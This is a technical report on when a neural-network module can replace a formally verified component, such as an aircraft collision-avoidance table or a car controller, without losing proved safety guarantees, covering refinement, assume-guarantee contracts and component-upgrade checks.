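# When a learned module can replace a verified component without losing the system's guarantees

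## Components, guarantees and refinement

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property, for instance that a car never hits the one in front. It requires a model of the system and a model of its surroundings, and the proof shows that the property holds in every behaviour the two models allow. As long as the models fit the real system, the proof covers every case, including trips of any length, while testing covers only the cases that someone ran. In this report, a guarantee is a property of the whole system that someone has proved under stated assumptions.

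Most verified systems consist of components, which are parts with defined inputs and outputs that an engineer can exchange for others with the same interface. A car's controller, for example, reads positions and speeds and returns an acceleration. The controller and the physical process it acts on form a closed loop, since the controller's outputs change the physical state, which it then reads as its next input.

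Suppose the proof relied on one of these components, and someone wants to replace it with a learned module, which is a component whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned module is usually a neural network, which passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, x). Training adjusts the matrices and vectors until the outputs fit the data. Because the proof was about the original component, we need a separate argument to establish whether the guarantee still holds with the learned module.

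### Why engineers make the exchange

One reason to replace a component with a learned module is to save memory. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which looks up its advice in a numeric table. For each combination of distance, angles, speeds, time to loss of vertical separation and previous advice, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table took up over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce its scores.

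That first network took about 50 times as long to run as the table lookup, and they had to split the job among 45 small networks to bring the runtime down to 0.97 times the table's. In other applications, speed is the main reason to use a network. A model predictive controller chooses each input by solving an optimisation problem while the system runs, which is demanding for small embedded hardware. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, train a network offline to imitate such a controller, so that the hardware only has to evaluate the network.

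A learned module may also improve average performance. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) lists passenger comfort, fewer collision warnings and energy efficiency among the things a network can learn to optimise. Sometimes a copy does slightly better than its original. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks of Julian and colleagues had 1.451 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table they copied, though so small a gap may be noise. The probability of the system reversing the direction of its advice rose from 2.7 to 3.1 percent.

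As Julian and colleagues point out, good average performance is not a guarantee, because simulation can check millions of states but never all of them. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) trained a network to drive behind another car on a highway. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs in which the car ahead braked hard. A verification tool then found 11,059 regions of the input space in which the network violated its safety specification, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

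### Refinement

Refinement lets a guarantee carry over from an old component to a new one. A new component refines an old one when everything the new one can do was already allowed of the old one. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (Prebet and Platzer, 2024) defines this exactly for programs that mix computation with physical motion. It treats a program as a set of pairs (ν, ω), where ω is a state the program can reach from the starting state ν. Then α refines β, written α ≤ β, when every pair in α is also in β.

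A refining program has either all of the original program's behaviours or only some of them, and no new ones. Refinement is therefore most useful when the original description leaves choices open. A control envelope, for example, lists all the actions proved safe in each state and leaves open which of them a controller takes.

Prebet and Platzer also allow refinement to be conditional. The formula φ → α ≤ β requires inclusion only from starting states where φ is true. This is important for networks because they may behave oddly on inputs that never occur in the running system.

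Two facts turn refinement into a tool for replacement. Preoteasa and Tripakis (2018), in *Towards Compositional Feedback in Non-Deterministic and Non-Input-Receptive Systems*, describe them as the main theorems that a theory of components typically provides:

- Composition preserves refinement. If A′ refines A and B′ refines B, then A′ combined with B′ refines A combined with B.
- Refinement preserves properties. If A′ refines A, and A satisfies the property φ, then A′ satisfies φ.

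Let S(A) be a system made of the component A and the rest of the system, R. Someone has proved that S(A) satisfies φ, and A′ refines A. The replacement theorem follows in three lines:

1. R refines R, because every behaviour of R is a behaviour of R.
2. A′ refines A and R refines R, so S(A′) refines S(A), because composition preserves refinement.
3. S(A) satisfies φ, so S(A′) satisfies φ, because refinement preserves the property.

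What the engineer gains is a smaller problem. The check compares A′ with A, and nobody has to verify the whole system again.

When refinement means inclusion and the parts run one after the other, both facts are easy to show. Suppose A′ takes the system from ν to some state μ, and R then takes it from μ to ω. The step from ν to μ is also a step of A, so A followed by R can also get from ν to ω. The same argument applies to each pass through the loop. The new system can therefore reach only states that the old one could, so if φ is true in every state the old system can reach, it is true in every state the new one can reach. This covers properties of the form "the system never reaches a bad state", but other kinds of property need more care.

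Other ways of connecting components may not preserve refinement. Preoteasa and Tripakis give an example in which component A takes inputs u and x and may return any output v. Component A′ takes the same inputs but must return some v different from u, so A′ refines A. If the output is connected straight back to the input u, with no delay, then u must equal v. A can satisfy this, but A′ has no possible output for any x, since v would have to both equal u and differ from it. In their theory a component that rejects every input cannot replace one that accepts them all, so the simple definition of feedback fails to preserve refinement, and they construct another that does. Under bare inclusion, the problem is instead that a component with no behaviours refines everything, so a module that never answers would pass the test.

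Engineers also use the replacement argument where no learning is involved. Prebet and Platzer consider a car that must stop before a wall. A controller that runs at least every T seconds is more realistic than one that always runs before a critical event, but it is harder to verify. They therefore prove safety for the easier version, then prove that the realistic version refines it. For the highway car, Prebet and colleagues proved collision-freedom for a controller free to choose any acceleration that passes the safety checks. They then showed, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that a controller restricted to braking, idling or accelerating, with the checks still in place, refines the general one and is therefore also collision-free.

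### A car that must stay above zero

Prebet and colleagues introduce their method with a much simpler car, and a version of it is enough to show nearly everything a replacement involves. The car sits at position p on a line and must keep p > 0; one can picture a wall at zero. A controller sets the velocity v directly, with immediate effect, and runs at least once every T seconds. The control envelope allows any v with

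p + Tv > 0.

In words: if the car held velocity v for the longest possible wait, it would still be short of the wall.

The guarantee is that p > 0 at all times, for a trip of any length, if p > 0 at the start. The proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system keeps. Here the invariant is p > 0 itself, with T a fixed positive number. Suppose that p > 0 when the controller runs, and that it sets some v inside the envelope. After t seconds, where t lies between 0 and T, the car is at p + tv, and

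p + tv = (1 − t/T) · p + (t/T) · (p + Tv).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of p and p + Tv, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Both values are positive, so the average is too. The car therefore stays above zero throughout the wait, including the moment the controller next runs, and the same argument applies again from there.

Because the proof doesn't refer to a particular controller, it covers every controller that stays inside the envelope, which is why people verify envelopes.

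Suppose the controller now in use sets v = −p/(2T), with T = 0.1 s, so v = −5p. Then p + Tv = p/2, which is positive whenever p is, so under the condition p > 0 this controller refines the envelope and the guarantee applies to it. If it runs exactly every 0.1 s, it halves the distance to the wall each time. A car that starts 1 m away moves towards the wall at 5 m/s, is 0.5 m away after 0.1 s, slows to 2.5 m/s, and continues this way without ever reaching the wall.

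### Matching the old controller or staying inside the envelope

Someone now trains a network to replace v = −5p. It is natural to ask whether the network behaves like the old controller. One can also ask whether it stays inside the envelope. The two questions sound alike and have different answers, as three candidate modules show (T = 0.1 s throughout):

| New module | Difference from the old controller | p + Tv | Does p > 0 hold? |
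|---|---|---|---|
| v = −8p | 3p | 0.2p | Yes |
| v = 0 | 5p | p | Yes |
| v = −5p − 0.05 | 0.05 m/s everywhere | 0.5p − 0.005 | No |

The module v = −8p drives the car toward the wall 60 percent faster than the old controller did, yet the guarantee still holds. The module v = −5p − 0.05 never differs from the old controller by more than 5 centimetres per second, an error that most people would accept in a test report. But its output leaves the envelope when p is 0.01 m or less. If the car starts 1 m from the wall and the module runs every tenth of a second, the car is about 2 mm past the wall at the end of the seventh period.

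So for p > 0 a network g only has to satisfy the envelope, which with T = 0.1 s means that g(p) > −10p for every p > 0. Prebet and colleagues state the same condition for their toy car as a query to a verification tool: if p > 0, then p + Tv⁺ > 0, where v⁺ is the velocity the network returns. Teuber and colleagues prove the general version, that a network has to satisfy the envelope only in states inside the invariant, because the envelope's guarantee holds only for those states. The network may therefore return any value for p ≤ 0.

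Requiring the network to refine the old controller would be far stricter. The old controller has exactly one output for each position, so a module that always produces an output could refine it only by returning the same number as the controller at every position. A network trained on samples will almost never match it at every position.

The envelope also permits the module v = 0, which keeps the car safe by never moving it. If anyone downstream relied on the old controller to move the car toward the wall, the envelope does not preserve that behavior, and the specification would have to include it as a separate property.

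ACAS Xu shows the same split. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks in a widely used set with the certified tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 percent of states where the tables advised "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 percent of states where the tables called for a turn. These networks are therefore poor copies of the tables where the advice matters most. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 percent agreement on turns for their single large network, so agreement may depend heavily on which network is tested.

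Boniol and colleagues then checked the tables themselves against ten safety properties that earlier researchers had written for the networks. Four of the ten fail on at least one of the five tables. The earlier proofs covered only a few of the networks, so part of the discrepancy may come from regions that nobody had checked. Even so, a perfect copy of the tables would break those four properties too, which is awkward for anyone who treats the old component as the standard.

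The tables' advice can be copied exactly without learning. Boniol and colleagues stored it as binary decision diagrams, a data structure that saves space by sharing repeated sub-decisions. The diagrams need 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, against 944 MB for the table and about 0.5 MB for the networks. Because they give the table's advice in every state, refinement is trivial for the advice. But the diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when several intruders are near, so they cannot replace the tables in those encounters. If saving memory is the only goal, it is probably worth looking for an exact compression of this sort before training a network.

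Staying close to the old component's behavior still helps when the old design left room for error. Alsmeier and colleagues design their predictive controller to tolerate a fixed error in its inputs, so the guarantee also holds for any network that stays within that error. The toy controller has no fixed margin for error, because its margin is p/2, which shrinks to zero as the car nears the wall.

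### The order of work

For the toy car the specification was one inequality. In a real system somebody has to find it, and a replacement then proceeds in roughly this order:

1. Read the system's proof and extract what it requires of the component, usually as a contract, which pairs what the component may assume about its inputs with what it must ensure about its outputs.
2. Choose a sense of refinement that preserves the property in question.
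3. Rule out crashes, invalid values and late answers, which a comparison of valid outputs does not catch.
4. Try to prove that the network meets the specification in every state inside the invariant.
5. If the only available result is a bound on the distance from the old component, work out whether the system tolerates an error of that size.
6. Where proof fails, check each answer before the system uses it, or run a monitor that hands control to a verified fallback.
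7. Where neither proof nor checking is possible, collect statistical evidence and state how much weaker it is.
8. Make sure that the result applies to the code that actually runs, and establish it again after retraining.

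## Finding what the system's proof requires of the component

The first task is to find which facts about the old component the proof used. These are usually a small fraction of the true facts about the component. The toy car's proof, for example, never used the old controller's exact formula.

Engineers write the needed facts as a contract (A, G), where A is the condition on the inputs and G the condition on the outputs. For the toy car, A is p > 0 and G is p + Tv > 0. A contract (A, G) can stand in for another contract (A′, G′) if it assumes no more and ensures at least as much. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, write this as

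A′ ⇒ A and (G ∨ ¬A) ⇒ (G′ ∨ ¬A′),

where ⇒ means "implies", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The ¬A is there because a component owes nothing on inputs outside its assumption.

If two contracts both keep the system safe, the weaker one is more useful for a replacement, since more networks can meet it. The engineer therefore looks for the weakest contract under which the proof still holds.

### The assume-guarantee rule

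Call the component M₂, the rest of the system M₁, and the proved property P. The assume-guarantee rule splits the proof at the interface between M₁ and M₂. It uses a statement C about how M₂ behaves at that interface, and it has two premises:

1. Any system that contains M₁ and satisfies C also satisfies P.
2. M₂ satisfies C, whatever surrounds it.

If both are true, M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) spells out the argument. The combined system satisfies C by the second premise, and since it contains M₁, it satisfies P by the first. The literature calls C an assumption because the proof about M₁ assumes it, but for whoever builds M₂ it is the requirement.

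Checking the first premise takes roughly as much computation as verifying M₁ with C in place of the component. That can be a lot, because the number of states a model checker has to explore grows exponentially with the number of state variables. But the engineer only has to do this check once. Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* that the same C can be reused for any later component, so only the second premise needs a new check.

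The second premise is about the new component alone. For a small network that reads a few numbers, a verification tool may be able to prove or disprove it. For a network that reads camera images, this may be infeasible, because C would have to hold for every image the camera could take.

Many existing proofs instead rest on one large invariant for the whole system, with the facts about the component scattered through it. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give each component its own contract and local invariant, and the local invariants together form an invariant for the whole system. One example is a database protocol in which a manager tells several servers to commit or abort a transaction, and no two servers may end up disagreeing. In their toy version, the manager may order a commit only after every server has reported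 that it is ready, and must never order both a commit and an abort. Nothing in the safety property restricts when it aborts, so a learned module could probably take over that decision. They also applied the method to a larger protocol used at the database company MongoDB, though it needed some human help.

### Why circular arguments need care

Often each half of a system works correctly only if the other half does. Suppose two components are each guaranteed to output 0 as long as their input is 0, and an engineer connects each one's output to the other's input. The two guarantees don't ensure that both components output 0. Both could output 1 forever without violating either guarantee, because neither would ever receive a 0.

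The argument can be made sound if each component's guarantee depends only on earlier steps. Suppose both components start by outputting 0, and each is guaranteed to output 0 at the next step if all its inputs so far were 0. Then, by induction, they output 0 forever. The toy car's proof has this form. The network satisfies the envelope only where p > 0, and p stays positive only because the network satisfied the envelope earlier. The proof is sound because the car starts at a positive position and each run of the controller depends only on what happened before it.

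This reasoning does not work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If each component guarantees that it will eventually send a message provided that it eventually receives one, both guarantees hold even if neither ever sends one. The rule above avoids this problem by requiring M₂ to satisfy C without relying on M₁, although C may itself be an implication, as it is for the toy car. A contract extracted from a circular proof must also preserve the proof's timing, because the induction may fail if a new component's output depends instantly on an input that the old one read with a delay.

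### Computing the weakest contract

The weakest contract for M₁ and P is the condition C that a component satisfies exactly when the system containing it satisfies P. So if the new component fails the check against C, the new system violates P.

In 2002 Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer showed how to compute it for finite-state systems. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted the algorithm to learned perception. Their version runs as follows:

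1. Combine M₁ with an automaton that enters an error state whenever P fails, and hide every event that is not part of the chosen interface.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If M₁ can reach an error from some state by its own moves, mark that state as an error too, because the component gets no chance to prevent it.
3. Track the set of states that M₁ might be in after each sequence of events. If a set contains an error, treat the whole set as an error.
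4. Add a harmless state for sequences that M₁ never produces, so that the contract does not restrict them.
5. Delete the error state. The remaining automaton is the contract.

In a small example, the toy car sits on a row of cells with the wall at cell 0. A command moves it 0, 1 or 2 cells toward the wall. In cell 1 the ground slopes, and the car rolls into the wall before the controller runs again, so Step 2 marks cell 1 as an error. The resulting contract limits the command in cell k to at most k − 2. In cell 2 it forbids a command of 1, even though that command doesn't itself move the car into the wall.

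The weakest contract also depends on which events it can mention, and it becomes stricter when less information is visible. Suppose the wheels sometimes slip and the car moves one cell less than commanded. A contract that mentions the position can allow another move after a slip. A contract that can mention only the commands has to be safe even when no slip occurs, so a car that starts in cell 4 must never receive commands that add up to more than 2.

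Step 3 can produce exponentially many sets, so researchers also learn the contract by trial and error. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe a method based on L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton through queries. The first queries are single sequences of events, which a model checker runs against M₁. L* then constructs a whole automaton as a candidate for C. If the first premise fails for this C, the model checker returns a sequence that C wrongly allows, and L* revises C. If the first premise holds, the model checker tests the second premise on the actual component. A failure there means either that the component makes the system unsafe or that C was too strict and L* has to relax it.

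This method stops as soon as it has an answer, which may be long before it reaches the weakest contract. Stopping early saves work in the original proof, but if the method stopped because the old component satisfied a strict C, a new component may violate C and still be safe. The engineer should then continue the learning with the new component before rejecting it. For finite-state systems the process always ends, in the worst case at the weakest contract. Frenkel and colleagues show that, for programs that handle data, a finite automaton cannot always express the weakest contract.

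Where the specification consists of formulas over numbers, the corresponding operation is the quotient. It takes a target contract for the system and the contract of the part that stays, and returns the largest contract for the missing part. Narter and colleagues use it on an emergency-braking system whose vehicle follows a speed command to within 0.5 m/s. With an obstacle d metres ahead, the speed one second later must be at most d − 1 m/s. The supervisor that issues the commands can meet this limit, despite the tracking error, by keeping them at or below d − 1.5 m/s, so at 5 m it may command at most 3.5 m/s. The target also requires the vehicle to make progress when the road is clear, which rules out a module that always commands zero. Their procedures give up some exactness to stay sound, so the computed contract may be stricter than necessary.

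### A contract for a network that reads camera images

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried their method on an experimental system that keeps an aeroplane near the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A conventional controller then steers the plane left, right or straight on. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

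They put the controller and a simplified model of the plane's motion in M₁, and the camera and network in M₂. With perfect estimates, the model checker found no errors. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and computed which estimates the system could tolerate.

In the coarsest version, distance and heading each take three values, so there are nine possible estimates. When the plane is between 2.7 and 8 metres off to one side and its heading error is between 11.66 and 35 degrees in the matching direction, three of the nine are acceptable, even though two of them are wrong. All three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command in that state. So the proof requires the network to be accurate enough to get the steering right, and a test that counts every wrong estimate as a failure is stricter than that.

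The contracts were small. In the coarsest version, the contract that mentions only the estimates had 7 states, while M₁ had 99. With 303 possible estimates, the contract had 301 states and M₁ had 92,709, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop. These results apply to a discrete model of the plane's motion, so the contract is only as reliable as that model.

The second premise remained unproved. Păsăreanu and colleagues call it infeasible to check, because nobody has an adequate mathematical model of the camera and its surroundings, and propose using the contract for testing, training and run-time monitoring instead. A monitor that receives only the estimates has the same problem as the slipping car. It must allow for every position the plane might be in, which makes the contract stricter. Using error rates from 11,108 images, they estimated how often two versions of the network would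 violate this stricter contract. For both, the probability of at least one violation approached 1 as the run grew longer. A violation does not mean that the plane leaves the taxiway, but a monitor that will almost certainly intervene eventually may be impractical.

Later work weakens the second premise to a statement about probabilities. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) treats lighting conditions separately because TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark scenes. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds its model of perception from sampled runs.

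### Safe in one program and unsafe in another

A contract that comes from M₁ applies to one system, so the same replacement can succeed in one system and fail in another. McCamant and Ernst (2003), in *Predicting Problems Caused by Component Upgrades*, show this with ordinary software, using a routine called swap that exchanges the elements at positions i and j of an array. The old version copies one element to a temporary variable. The new version uses three bitwise exclusive-or operations instead. It works unless i and j are equal, in which case the first operation combines the element with itself, which gives zero, and the value is lost.

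Bubble sort only swaps neighbouring elements, so it can use the new version. Selection sort sometimes swaps an element with itself, and the new version fills its array with zeros. Both programs worked correctly with the old version.

To predict this without a written specification, McCamant and Ernst use Daikon, a tool that watches a program run and reports properties that held every time. They apply it to the old component inside the program, which gives a precondition U_pre on the calls and a postcondition U_post on the results. They also apply it to the new component in its vendor's tests, which gives T_pre and T_post. A theorem prover then checks the consistency condition:

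U_pre ⇒ T_pre and (U_pre ∧ T_post) ⇒ U_post,

where ∧ means "and". The first part says that the program calls the component only in ways that the vendor has tested. Selection sort fails here, because the vendor's tests always had i ≠ j. The second part says that the tested behaviour gives the program everything it got before. After each swap in bubble sort, for example, the element at i is smaller than the one at j. The vendor's tests do not show this in general, but it follows because bubble sort calls swap only when the elements are in the wrong order.

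Behavioural subtyping, a common stricter rule, leaves U_pre out of the second part and requires T_post ⇒ U_post. This rule can reject a component as a replacement for itself. For example, if a program only ever increments even numbers, Daikon reports that the result is always odd. The vendor tests the same routine on all integers, so the properties inferred from those tests do not imply that the result is odd.

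In *Formalizing Lightweight Verification of Software Component Composition*, McCamant and Ernst prove that the condition is sufficient when one program calls one library procedure that has no visible side effects. U_pre is true at every call, so the first part of the condition implies that the arguments satisfy T_pre. The procedure's behaviour then makes T_post true of the arguments and the result. The second part then implies U_post, which the program needs to continue safely. They prove this for a simple language without loops or recursion.

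The theorem assumes that the four descriptions are true of every possible run, but Daikon infers its descriptions from a finite number of runs, so approval based on Daikon alone is evidence, not a guarantee. The same two implications do preserve the system's guarantee if someone has proved that the network satisfies T_post on all inputs that satisfy T_pre, and has proved for the rest of the system that U_pre holds and U_post is sufficient.

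McCamant and Ernst only outline a proof for upgrades that involve several components. While working on it, they found that their earlier algorithm for these upgrades could approve unsafe ones.

### How well the upgrade check worked

In the 2003 case studies, the tool compared versions of a Perl module for decimal arithmetic as used by a currency program. It checked 1,130 properties in about five seconds and approved an upgrade in which 163 lines had changed. It rejected another upgrade because of a bug fix. The old version had treated $1.67 and $1.75 as equal, and without a specification the tool could not distinguish the correction from a new fault.

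In the largest test, McCamant and Ernst (2004), *Early Identification of Incompatibilities in Multi-component Upgrades*, tested an upgrade of the Linux C library, which nearly every program on the system uses, with 48 programs. Few formal tests of the library existed, so for each program they used the other programs' calls as the test suite. Of the 76 procedures they examined, the tool approved 57, found real differences in 10 and raised what they believe were false alarms about 9. Some false alarms arose because Daikon had found accidental patterns in uninitialised memory.

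All 48 programs appeared to work with both versions of the library, so even the 10 real differences did no visible harm. The average program had 2.69 flagged procedures to inspect, which seems a tolerable amount of work. To sort the warnings, McCamant and Ernst also compare the old component with itself. Any warning from that comparison must be false, so the same warning from the real upgrade is less likely to matter.

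The tool also flagged two changes that had caused problems in practice, but McCamant and Ernst chose these changes knowing they were incompatible, so they are weaker evidence about how many harmful changes the tool would miss.

### Behaviour that no contract states

Those two changes show how this step usually goes wrong. A component can follow its specification more closely than its predecessor and still break the programs around it. One change was in utimes, which sets the time stamp on a file. The maintainers began rounding times to the nearest second instead of rounding down, so some files got time stamps slightly in the future, and the build tool make stopped with an error. The other was in mktime, which converts dates to numbers. The maintainers made it reject dates before 1970 because they read the official specification that way, and the date command then refused dates it had previously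 accepted.

Programs also commonly depend on a fixed order. McCamant and Ernst describe a component that must return all elements of a collection and happens to return them sorted. The surrounding program may come to depend on that order and fail when a faster version returns the same elements in a different one. The scores missing from the compressed ACAS Xu tables are a related problem.

Learned modules are likely to disturb regularities of this kind. Suppose the braking force in an old table always increased as the gap closed, and another program uses binary search to find the distance at which braking starts. That search relies on the table being monotone. A network can stay close to the table everywhere and still have small bumps, which may make the search return the wrong distance. Other parts of the system may also rely on the old component's typical speed. If it always responded in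 one millisecond, someone may have scheduled another task on that basis without writing it down.

If the first premise has a complete formal proof, the property P cannot depend on anything that C leaves out. Hidden dependencies on the old component are still possible in three cases. The original proof may have used the component's code directly instead of a contract. The formal model may omit part of the real system, such as the scheduler. Or users may care about something that P does not mention.

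A direct test for the first of these is to replace the component in the proof with one that may return anything C allows, then run the proof again. If the proof fails, the counterexample shows which fact was missing. For the other two, it helps to run the real system with a stand-in that obeys the contract but otherwise differs as much as possible from the old component. The stand-in can shuffle results whose order the contract leaves open, return unusual but permitted values, and vary its response time within the stated limit. Daikon can help find hidden dependencies, because any property it reports for the old component that isn't in the contract may be one. None of these methods will reliably find a dependency that shows up only in rare situations.

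### When nobody wrote the contract down

Sometimes the old component was verified together with everything else, and no separate contract exists. If the rest of the system has a finite model of manageable size, an engineer can compute the weakest contract from it. Otherwise the engineer has to guess a contract and test the guess.

The guess can come from any source, including Daikon's output, because proving the first premise checks it. Suppose Daikon reports twenty properties of the old component. If the rest of the system provably satisfies P under them, they form a valid contract, even if one of them held in the recorded runs only by chance. The new component has to satisfy all twenty, whether or not the old one always did.

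Such a contract will probably be too strict, because it includes accidental features of the old component. The engineer can remove one property at a time and repeat the proof, leaving the property out if the proof still succeeds. Each removal requires another run of the proof, so it makes sense to start with the properties that are hardest for the network to meet.

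## Which guarantees survive refinement and which do not

Once the engineer has a contract, they next choose a definition of refinement that preserves the guarantee. The inclusion used so far preserves guarantees that the system never reaches a bad state. It may be too weak for other guarantees, and for some, no definition of refinement is enough.

### Comparing whole runs

A trace is the sequence of states a system goes through in one run. Under trace inclusion, a new system refines an old one when every trace of the new system is also a trace of the old one. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of traces. For example, "the car stays at p > 0" is the set of all traces in which p is always positive. A system satisfies a trace property when all its traces belong to the set, so removing traces cannot cause a violation.

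Engineers usually prove trace inclusion with a simulation, since they can't compare infinitely many traces one by one. A simulation is a relation between the states of the new system and those of the old one. The initial states must be related. Whenever the new system takes a step, the old one must be able to take a matching step from the related state, and the resulting states must also be related. By induction, the old system can then match any run of the new one. The two systems may store different information. For instance, if a network keeps an internal memory that the old table lacked, the relation can ignore it.

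### At least the old inputs, at most the old outputs

Inclusion is the wrong test when a component may reject inputs. Suppose a replacement for the toy car's controller v = −5p accepts only positions p ≥ 0.1 m, the range its training data covered, and returns exactly −5p for them. Every input-output pair it produces is also a pair of the old controller, so it passes the inclusion test even though it rejects positions the old controller accepted.

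If the car starts 1 m from the wall and the module runs every 0.1 s, the module returns a velocity at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 m. It rejects the next call, at 0.0625 m. If the motor keeps the last velocity, 0.625 m/s toward the wall, the car reaches the wall 0.1 s later.

Preoteasa and Tripakis avoid this by describing a component with two conditions. L(x) means that x is a legal input, and r(x, y) means that the component may return y for x. A component with L′ and r′ refines one with L and r when, for all x and y,

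L(x) ⇒ L′(x) and (L(x) ∧ r′(x, y)) ⇒ r(x, y).

The new component must accept every input the old one accepted, and for each of those inputs it may return only outputs the old one could have returned. It may return anything on inputs the old component rejected. The truncated controller fails the first requirement because it rejects some inputs that the old component accepted.

Refinement lets a component accept more inputs but not produce new outputs, so that its connections to other components stay safe. When one component passes its output to another, the connection is safe if every output the sender may produce is legal for the receiver. Removing possible outputs from the sender or adding legal inputs to the receiver keeps the connection safe, but adding outputs or removing legal inputs can break it.

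Rejecting an input is also different from giving an arbitrary answer to it. In Preoteasa and Tripakis's square root example, a routine that returns arbitrary values for negative numbers can replace one that rejects them, but not the other way round. A neural network normally computes an output for any list of numbers of the right length, so the network itself will usually satisfy the input half of refinement. The code around it is more likely to violate that condition, for example if someone added a range check to reject inputs that the training data didn't cover.

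Alternating simulation applies the same rule at every step of a system with states. It is useful when someone has computed a controller on a simplified model and wants to use it on the real system. Meyer, Girard and Witrant (2017), in *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models*, use a special case called feedback refinement. A map H takes each state of the real system to a state of the model, and two conditions must hold:

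- Every command available in a model state is also available in the real states that H maps to it.
- Under such a command, the real system moves only to states that H maps to successors the model predicted.

If the real system refines the model, a controller that keeps the model safe also keeps the real system safe. In real state x, the controller looks up the corresponding model state H(x) and issues the command it would have issued there. This also covers replacing a component of the system being controlled, such as putting a learned motor driver underneath an old controller. The driver must accept every command the controller may send, and it must move the car only to states the model allows.

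Any such model also has a largest safety controller, which lists for each state every command that at least one safety controller would allow. It is in effect the model's widest control envelope. A network that always picks a listed command is safe, because every listed command leads only to states that also have listed commands.

### Objects that keep state between calls

*A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) gives a similar rule for objects in programs, requiring that any property provable about objects of a type also holds for objects of its subtypes. Matching data types do not ensure this. A stack and a queue can both have methods that add and remove an element, but a program written for a stack will probably fail with a queue.

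Liskov and Wing require each new method's precondition to be no stronger than the old one's, and its postcondition to be no weaker. A bag's removal method may return any element, so a stack, which returns the newest, can replace a bag. A 32-bit integer cannot replace a 64-bit one, because some operations that used to succeed would fail.

These checks treat each call separately, but an object also keeps state between calls. A subtype may have extra methods that change this state. When two programs share the object, one can call an extra method that is missing from the supertype the other was written for. Liskov and Wing address this with a constraint that relates any earlier state of the object to any later one, such as a rule that a bag's capacity never changes. Alternatively, the designer can show that the old methods could have produced the extra method's effect. For example, replacing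 the top element of a stack has the same effect as removing it and adding another.

For a learned module, the extra method might update the module's weights while the system runs. Each answer could still meet its postcondition. But if another part of the system relies on getting the same answer to the same question twice, an update between the two calls breaks that part, and only a constraint across calls would reveal the problem. Liskov and Wing deal only with safety properties, which forbid something bad, and leave out liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually.

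### Components that wait for each other

Trace inclusion accepts a component that never answers. CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a language for describing components that exchange messages, has a stricter comparison based on failures. A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a sequence of events and X is a set of events that the component may refuse after s.

Suppose an old server always offers a reply after a request, and a new one stops after the request. The new server's traces are all permitted, but it has a failure that the old one lacked, because it refuses "reply" after "request". Failures-divergences refinement requires every failure of the new component to be a failure of the old one. It also requires every divergence of the new component, meaning an event sequence after which it may work internally forever, to be a divergence of the old one. This kind of refinement preserves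 freedom from deadlock because a deadlock is a failure in which the component refuses every event.

A replacement often adds features as well. Dihego, Sampaio and Oliveira (2020), in *A refinement checking based strategy for component-based systems evolution*, consider a TV remote control whose new version has extra brightness and contrast buttons under a lid. A user who never opens the lid should notice no difference. Hiding the new events and checking refinement on the rest isn't enough to show this, because the new version also uses the old up and down buttons to adjust the picture, and hiding those would hide the volume control too.

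Dihego and colleagues instead require convergence. After a new input, the component may deviate for a finite number of steps, but it must then offer what the old one would have offered. They prove that their extension relations preserve deadlock freedom, and a model checker can test the relations automatically. They also note that some weaker relations in earlier work allow deadlock. A learned module with additional commands would need a check of this kind, since ordinary refinement does not allow new events.

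### Why feedback is harder

When one component feeds another in series, the receiver must accept any output the sender can produce. Feedback without delay requires a component's output to equal its own input. A refinement may remove the outputs that meet this requirement, as in the earlier example where v had to differ from u.

Preoteasa and Tripakis instead define feedback by repeated computation. The value on the feedback wire starts as unknown, and the component runs repeatedly, each time taking its previous output as the new value. An input to the loop is legal only if every possible path settles on a known value and none leads to a rejection.

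When an AND gate's output feeds back into one of its inputs, the loop settles if the other input is false, because the output is then false whatever the unknown fed-back value is. If the other input is true, the output remains unknown, and the loop rejects that input. In the earlier example, neither component's loop settles, so both reject every input and refinement holds again. The drawback is that the old component's loop, which the simple definition accepted, is now illegal.

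The problem is much easier if feedback is delayed, so that the output at one step becomes the input at the next. The component that must return something different from u then only has to return something different from its previous output. Preoteasa and Tripakis prove that feedback with a one-step delay also preserves refinement, and they checked all their results in the theorem prover Isabelle. The toy car's controller belongs to this case, because its command affects only the positions it reads later. An engineer whose components exchange values within a single step should examine the loop before relying on the replacement theorem.

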